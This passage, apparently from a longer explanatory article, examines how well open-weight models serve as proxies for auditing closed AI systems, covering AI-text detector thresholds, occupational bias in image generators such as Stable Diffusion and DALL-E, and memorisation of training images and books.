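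An ablation supports this reading. NeuroStat's average AUC was 0.746 with only the token-probability branch, 0.749 with only the style branch, and 0.834 with both. Replacing Qwen2-0.5B with the newer and larger Qwen3.5-0.8B lowered the overall AUC to 0.781, but increasing the training data from 500 pairs to 5,000 raised the average from 0.834 to 0.865.

Li and colleagues also write that NeuroStat beats the strongest rival, DetectAnyLLM, on every closed source. But they compare NeuroStat's score on each source with DetectAnyLLM's average of 0.771 over all six, so DetectAnyLLM could score higher on one of them.

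### Post-training, editing and short texts

Much of a chatbot's recognisable style comes from post-training, in which developers train a base model on examples and ratings of good answers. An open scorer that was trained on little text in that style may assign it no higher probability than human writing. In Wong and colleagues' tests, GPT-Neo's plain log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.907 on GPT-3.5 text but only 0.676 on GPT-4 Turbo text. Some of that drop may come from differences between the texts, since the two models' samples belong to different collections.

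Post-training also leaves a trace that a detector can use. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) scores a text by

r(x) = log [ p_tuned(x) / p_base(x) ]

where both probabilities come from open models, one of them an instruction-tuned version of the other. A high score means that tuning made the text more probable, which suggests a chatbot wrote it. This can transfer to a closed model only if its developer's post-training favoured a similar style.

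Trained detectors can also have trouble with unfamiliar kinds of model. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested one on Kazakh text. When the researchers left one of four generators out of its training, the detector still caught at least 94.4% of that generator's text at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human writing. It had trouble, however, with generators built specifically for Kazakh.

Editing weakens the signal because these scores combine evidence from the whole text, and each word a person changes adds some evidence of human writing. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) points out that people often edit AI text before anyone checks it. Scoring is just as difficult in the reverse case, when a model polishes a person's draft. On the existing MIRAGE benchmark, Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.777 for Fast-DetectGPT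 on fully generated text and 0.572 on polished human text. It's also unclear how a polished draft should be classified, since a person supplied the content.

Short texts provide less evidence. In the example with three options per token, a writer who picks the likeliest token 65% of the time scores 3 over 100 tokens but 1.5 over 25. A threshold suited to essays would miss many one- or two-sentence comments written by chatbots.

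When a score averages over tokens, the more serious risk with short texts is falsely flagging human writing. An average of fewer tokens varies more, and its standard deviation doubles when the text is a quarter as long. A threshold set 2.33 standard deviations from the human average flags 1% of long human texts. For texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average and flags 12.2%. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives this calculation and also reports measured rates. With thresholds set to flag 5% of 200-token human texts, Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token ones. Plain log-likelihood flagged 1%, because the average human score also changed with length.

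### Thresholds that don't travel

A threshold chosen on one model's text can fail on another's, even when length stays the same. Wong and colleagues tested this by choosing detector settings on text from one model and applying them to text from another, using a benchmark that includes altered text. Fast-DetectGPT has few settings other than its threshold. When tuned on Claude Instant, it had an F1 score of 0.002 on GPT-3.5, 0.012 on Llama-2 and zero on Google's PaLM-2, so it caught almost nothing. Binoculars, tuned the same way, scored between 0.82 and 0.91 on those three models.

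The errors in that test were mostly missed machine text, but detectors can also flag human text as machine-written. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors using 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts, so that each detector flagged at most 5% of the human texts. On a second benchmark, the same thresholds flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts, depending on the detector.

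AUCs hide this problem. Most detection rates "at 5% false positives" do too, because their threshold is usually fitted to the test data. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that detectors got worse when the topic changed and on a new benchmark where both topic and generator could differ, and that scores on familiar data did not predict either drop.

Detectors are especially likely to mistake some kinds of human writing for machine text. Hans and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial detectors flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Binoculars classified 99.67% of a similar set correctly, and correcting the essays' grammar made no difference. It did flag three of 11 famous texts, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76, because such texts appear so often in training data that language models predict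 them almost word for word.

An organisation can control false accusations without any text from the closed model by setting its threshold on a sample of human writing of the same kind and length as the texts it will check. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, setting a separate threshold for each length brought the false positive rate back to 5% on average. But with those thresholds, none of the study's three detectors caught 80% of the machine text at any length up to 200 tokens.

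## Auditing bias and memorised training data through open models

A detector assesses a single item, but auditors often want to know about the generator itself, such as what kind of person it draws when asked for a doctor, or whether it reproduces pictures and books from its training data. A few studies have run the same test on open and closed systems, and their results show where testing an open system would have misled an auditor about a closed one.

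### Occupations in Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) used the open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and OpenAI's closed DALL-E 2 to generate portraits of people in 146 occupations. The occupations came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also publishes the share of women and of Black people in each.

The people in the portraits don't exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity to look up, and the team did not want to assign one by eye, so it used two indirect measures. For the first, a captioning model described each portrait and the team counted gendered words. Among captions with gendered words, 38% mentioned a woman for Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. Women's share of workers in the real occupations averaged 47%.

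For the second measure, the team generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that combined 17 terms for ethnicity with four for gender. They grouped these images into 24 clusters by visual similarity, then matched each occupational portrait to the most similar cluster. 40% of the portraits matched a single cluster, whose reference images came mainly from prompts for white men.

The table shows the percentage of portraits that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman" or with terms for Black people. For each group, the team ranked the occupations by that group's real share and divided them into fifths.

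| Fifth of occupations | Women, actual | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL-E 2 | Black workers, actual | SD 1.4 | SD 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
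| Highest | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

An auditor who had tested only Stable Diffusion would have correctly inferred that DALL-E 2 showed too few women, but badly underestimated the shortfall. The auditor would also have missed that DALL-E 2's share of Black people stayed between 3% and 6% whatever the occupation, whereas Stable Diffusion drew more Black people in occupations where more Black people work. The comparison with labour statistics is rough because a cluster is a group of similar-looking pictures, not a count of people.

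Even if the open and closed models had shared a base model, they might not have matched any better. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 other open models, all built on Stable Diffusion, and found that the diversity of their images varied with how developers had fine-tuned them.

Closed systems also differ from one another. According to *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), Black people appeared in 9% of Midjourney's occupational portraits, 5% of Stable Diffusion's and 2% of DALL-E 2's, compared with 12.6% of US workers. Using Stable Diffusion as a proxy would have overstated the under-representation of Black people in Midjourney's portraits and understated it in DALL-E 2's.

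### Audits of newer generators

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared newer systems on five occupations. Human annotators recorded the apparent gender and race of the person in each image. The table gives the percentage of women when the prompt did not mention diversity.

| Occupation | DALL-E 3 (closed) | Imagen 4 (closed) | FLUX.1-dev (open) | SDXL Turbo (open) |
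|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 70% | 50% | 56% | 0% |
| Nurse | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Software engineer | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | 70% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Athlete | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

FLUX.1-dev came within ten percentage points of Google's Imagen 4 on every occupation but differed widely from DALL-E 3 on most of them. An auditor could not have predicted this from what was known about the models beforehand. Each figure is based on at most ten images, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true share of about 19% to 81%, and the close match may be partly due to chance.

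The two models also differed on other measures. All the nurses Imagen generated were Asian, while 90% of FLUX's were white. With explicit requests for diversity in the prompts, the share of women among CEOs rose from 50% to 90% in Imagen and fell from 56% to 33% in FLUX. An open model that matches a closed one on one measure can therefore be a misleading proxy on another.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used far more images, 100 for each of 150 prompts. They tested the closed Imagen 4 Fast and two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The "proxies" in their title are occupations, places and surnames, not models. US courts accept these as indirect evidence of racial discrimination. The team compared the apparent race of the people in the images with census data for each prompt.

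Imagen over-represented white people more than the open models did, and the people it generated had lighter and more uniform skin tones. It also had the largest disparity for Black people on prompts with surnames and places. But Stable Diffusion deviated most from the census data overall, even though it produced the widest range of skin tones. Which model is more biased therefore depends on the measure. One weakness of the design is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the race of every person, including those generated by Google's own Imagen. If its errors vary with a generator's visual style, they could distort the comparison.

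### The product around the model

The software around DALL-E 3 probably explains its odd results in the table above. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, generated 50 images for each of 30 professions. Both open models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, produced only male CEOs. In DALL-E 3's images, 78% of CEOs were women, and women outnumbered men in 28 of the 30 professions.

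The responses from OpenAI's API showed at least much of the cause. The service rewrote every prompt before passing it to the model. For example, it expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a medical professional, "South Asian in descent and a woman by gender", in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the service still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

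Some simple algebra shows how little such a product's output reveals about its model. Let *p* be the share of women the model would draw from the user's own words, *r* the share of prompts that the service rewrites to specify a gender, and *w* the share of those rewrites that specify a woman. If the model follows its instructions, then

share of women in the output = (1 − *r*) · *p* + *r* · *w*

Suppose the output is 78% women. If the service rewrites half the prompts and 90% of the rewrites specify a woman, *p* must be 66%. If it specifies a gender every time, *r* is 1 and *p* drops out of the equation, so the model could be one that would draw only men without the rewrites. An open model might therefore closely resemble the closed model and still give the opposite result from the closed product.

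Output filters have a similar effect. If a model draws men and women equally often, but a filter blocks 20% of the images of women and 5% of those of men, images of women make up 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or 46%, of those users receive. Uneven filtering is a realistic concern. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two closed image generators, cites earlier work on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in which moderation was stricter for female-specific content than for male-specific content.

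A product may also tailor its output to the user, based on information such as a phone number that a downloaded model doesn't receive. Hammad and Sowah's fourth system was Meta's Emu, which they used through WhatsApp. When they requested images of a politician using a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag. The same request from a Ghanaian number produced Ghanaian flags.

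Luccioni and colleagues had already faced this problem with DALL-E 2. OpenAI had announced a technique for making its images of people more diverse, and many observers suspected that it worked by adding words to prompts. The team could not control for such additions or for filters, or tell whether the model had changed from one day to the next. They therefore refer to text-to-image "systems" rather than "models". Their figures for DALL-E 2 describe what customers received during the study, so they are useful for assessing the product's effects but are much weaker evidence of what DALL-E 2 learned from its training data.

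### Copied images in Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Memorisation is harder to audit from outside than bias, because the auditor has to recognise a training image when the generator reproduces it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's unreleased Imagen model alongside Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images are public. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which gave the team unusual access to Imagen.

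Their test on Stable Diffusion had four steps:

1. Find training images with many near-duplicates, which a model is more likely to memorise, and take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated.
2. Generate 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in all.
3. Flag a caption if at least ten of its 500 images are nearly identical to one another. A model composing something new should produce a different picture from each random starting point.
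4. Compare the flagged images with the training image.

For two images *a* and *b*, each consisting of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, the distance is

√( Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / *d* )

The team counted an image as copied if this distance was at most 0.15. For scale, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Under this strict rule, a recognisable new picture of Barack Obama doesn't count as a copy because it matches no particular photograph.

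For Imagen, the team used only the 1,000 most duplicated images, to save computing time. They also searched both models for copies of unusual images, those least similar to their nearest neighbours in the training set.

| Training images tested | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (open) | Imagen (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Most duplicated | 94 copied of 350,000 | 23 copied of 1,000 |
| Most unusual | 0 copied of 10,000 | 3 copied of 500 |

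Checking by eye raised the number of copies found for Stable Diffusion from 94 to 109. Nasr and colleagues conclude from the first row that Imagen memorised at a significantly higher rate, but the two samples differ, so the totals don't show which model copied duplicated images more often. Stable Diffusion's 350,000 images include many with far fewer duplicates than its top 1,000. If all 94 copies had come from that top 1,000, its rate there would have been 9.4%, well above Imagen's 2.3%.

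The second row is more telling. The three images that Imagen reproduced each appeared only once in its training data. An auditor using Stable Diffusion as a proxy would have made 20 times as many attempts, found no copies, and wrongly concluded that models of this kind don't copy unusual images. The size of the difference between the models is less certain. Among the 500 most unusual images for each model, Imagen copied three and Stable Diffusion copied none, but if both copied at the same rate, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three copies came from Imagen.

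Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller training set. Imagen had 2 billion weights, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Developers of closed models seldom publish all three facts, so an outsider would have had no good way to correct the proxy's result.

An outsider could not easily have repeated the test on Imagen either. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind have relied on aids such as known captions and a searchable training set. Google kept its training data private, and even Nasr and colleagues could not publish the images they had recovered from Imagen.

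### Books memorised by open language models

For text, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training.

The team moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, about ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model the first 50 tokens and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 to get the chance that it would reproduce them exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if this chance was at least 0.1%. Even 0.1% requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

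This is why they needed models that reveal token probabilities. An auditor who can only collect outputs needs about 1,000 attempts on average to see a continuation with a probability of 0.1%. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 windows, so testing this one short novel would take about 27 million generated passages. With the weights, a single pass through the model gives the exact probability for each window. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, know of no closed service since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that reports the probability of tokens chosen by the user.

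To check for false alarms, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and tested Llama models on four books published after those models were trained. Almost nothing crossed the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations.

The next table gives the share of each of two books that lies in passages a model would continue word for word with at least the stated probability. The training data for all three models included Books3. Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is one of the writers who sued Meta over its use of their books.

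| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% | *Harry Potter*, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% | *Sandman Slim*, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book so thoroughly that researchers could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole text from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". But it had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, and almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. An average over many books would have hidden how much memorisation varied between them.

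The differences between models matter even more when using one as a proxy. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size, had memorised 4% and 6%. Llama 3.1 had also memorised far more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1, although both came from the same company, are close in size and were trained on the same collection of books. An auditor could not have used any of these models to determine how much of a given novel GPT-4 had memorised.

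A court would face the same difficulty, since copyright claims concern a particular work. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation varies too much between books and models for authors to bring such claims as one class. The study also covers only models that continue a text, and a chatbot built on one of them may behave differently. Evidence about closed products has to come from the products themselves. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that some could be made to reproduce text from books, though not in every case.

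### Evidence about the specific system

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare four things an auditor might examine: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model, and the trained model. Developers can start from the same data, procedure or design and end up with models that behave differently, so only the trained model shows how a particular system behaves.

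Cen and Alur's reasoning is an even stronger argument against relying on a proxy model. If a company's own training data can't establish how its model behaves, a model that another company trained on different data can establish even less about it. Cen and Alur see a use for related open models, but only as a complement to black-box access. Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access is compatible with this, because they also want access to the system under audit.

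Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, which makes the missing step in a proxy audit easy to state. Let *g*(*f*) measure how far a system *f* exceeds what a rule allows, so that *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. The auditor presumes compliance and rejects it only on strong evidence. An audit of an open model *h* yields *g*(*h*). To say anything about *f*, the auditor has to assume that the two systems differ by no more than some amount δ:

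if |*g*(*f*) − *g*(*h*)| ≤ δ and *g*(*h*) > δ, then *g*(*f*) > 0

Suppose a rule allowed the share of women in generated portraits to fall at most ten points below the real share. In the middle fifth of occupations in *Stable Bias*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell short by 14.9 points, which gives *g*(*h*) = 4.9, and DALL-E 2 fell short by 41.1 points, which gives *g*(*f*) = 31.1. The two values differ by 26.2, so δ must be at least that large, which is far above *g*(*h*). An auditor who inferred from Stable Diffusion's result that DALL-E 2 broke the rule would have been right only by luck. The same inference from Stable Diffusion XL to DALL-E 3 would have been wrong for images of CEOs, because the open model generated no women and the closed product generated mostly women.

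The obvious way to estimate δ is to test both the proxy and the closed system, but an auditor who can do that no longer needs the proxy to reach a verdict. An auditor without access to the closed system might do better to ask for a change in the legal presumption. Cen and Alur note that if the law presumed non-compliance, the provider would have a reason to supply the evidence.

Michaelov and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that closed language models are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison and explaining behaviour. They argue that providers change versions, run hidden software around the model, and withhold probabilities and internal states. To illustrate the effect of changing versions, they cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023.

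The disagreement is mostly about what the researcher wants to know. Michaelov and colleagues are concerned with claims that should hold beyond the session that produced the outputs, such as explanations of a model's behaviour. They make exceptions for studies showing that a system can do something at all, and for studies of harm from products that people use. A bias or copyright audit often falls under those exceptions. If a service draws only male surgeons for its customers in March, those customers have still seen the biased images even if an update in June corrects the problem.

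Their objections do weaken one of Cen and Alur's claims, that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. The flags in Emu's pictures of politicians changed with the user's phone number, so an auditor in one country could have reported results that users in another never saw. Black-box evidence describes how the system treated the auditor, so an auditor who wants to describe how it treats the public has to sample from the kinds of accounts, places and dates that matter, and record them.

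### What a proxy audit can support

A proxy audit can suggest where to look for memorised data in a closed model. Nasr and colleagues found that nearly all the images they extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, and the books that Llama memorised most were often popular ones. An auditor with a limited budget for querying a closed service could reasonably begin with famous photographs and bestsellers. The three unusual images extracted from Imagen are a reason to test less common material as well.

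Open models are also useful for building and calibrating measuring tools. Nasr and colleagues' test for near-identical outputs uses only generated images, so it can run on a closed system. They checked its results on Stable Diffusion against the public training set, and it identified 50 memorised images among 175 million with no false positives. They then applied the same procedure to Imagen. Cooper and colleagues' method can't be used on closed services because it depends on probabilities that those services don't supply.

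A finding about a closed product requires output from that product, though sometimes very little. One long, nearly exact copy of a copyrighted passage is enough to show that a chatbot can reproduce the passage. A claim about how often it does so, or about the share of women among the surgeons it portrays, requires a proper sample of its output.

Open models can help explain the finding. While DALL-E 3 was available, an auditor could have collected its rewritten prompts and given them to Stable Diffusion XL, along with the originals. If Stable Diffusion XL had also drawn most CEOs as women from the rewritten prompts, that would have been good evidence that rewriting alone can produce such a reversal. The test would not have shown what DALL-E 3's own model would have drawn from the word "CEO".
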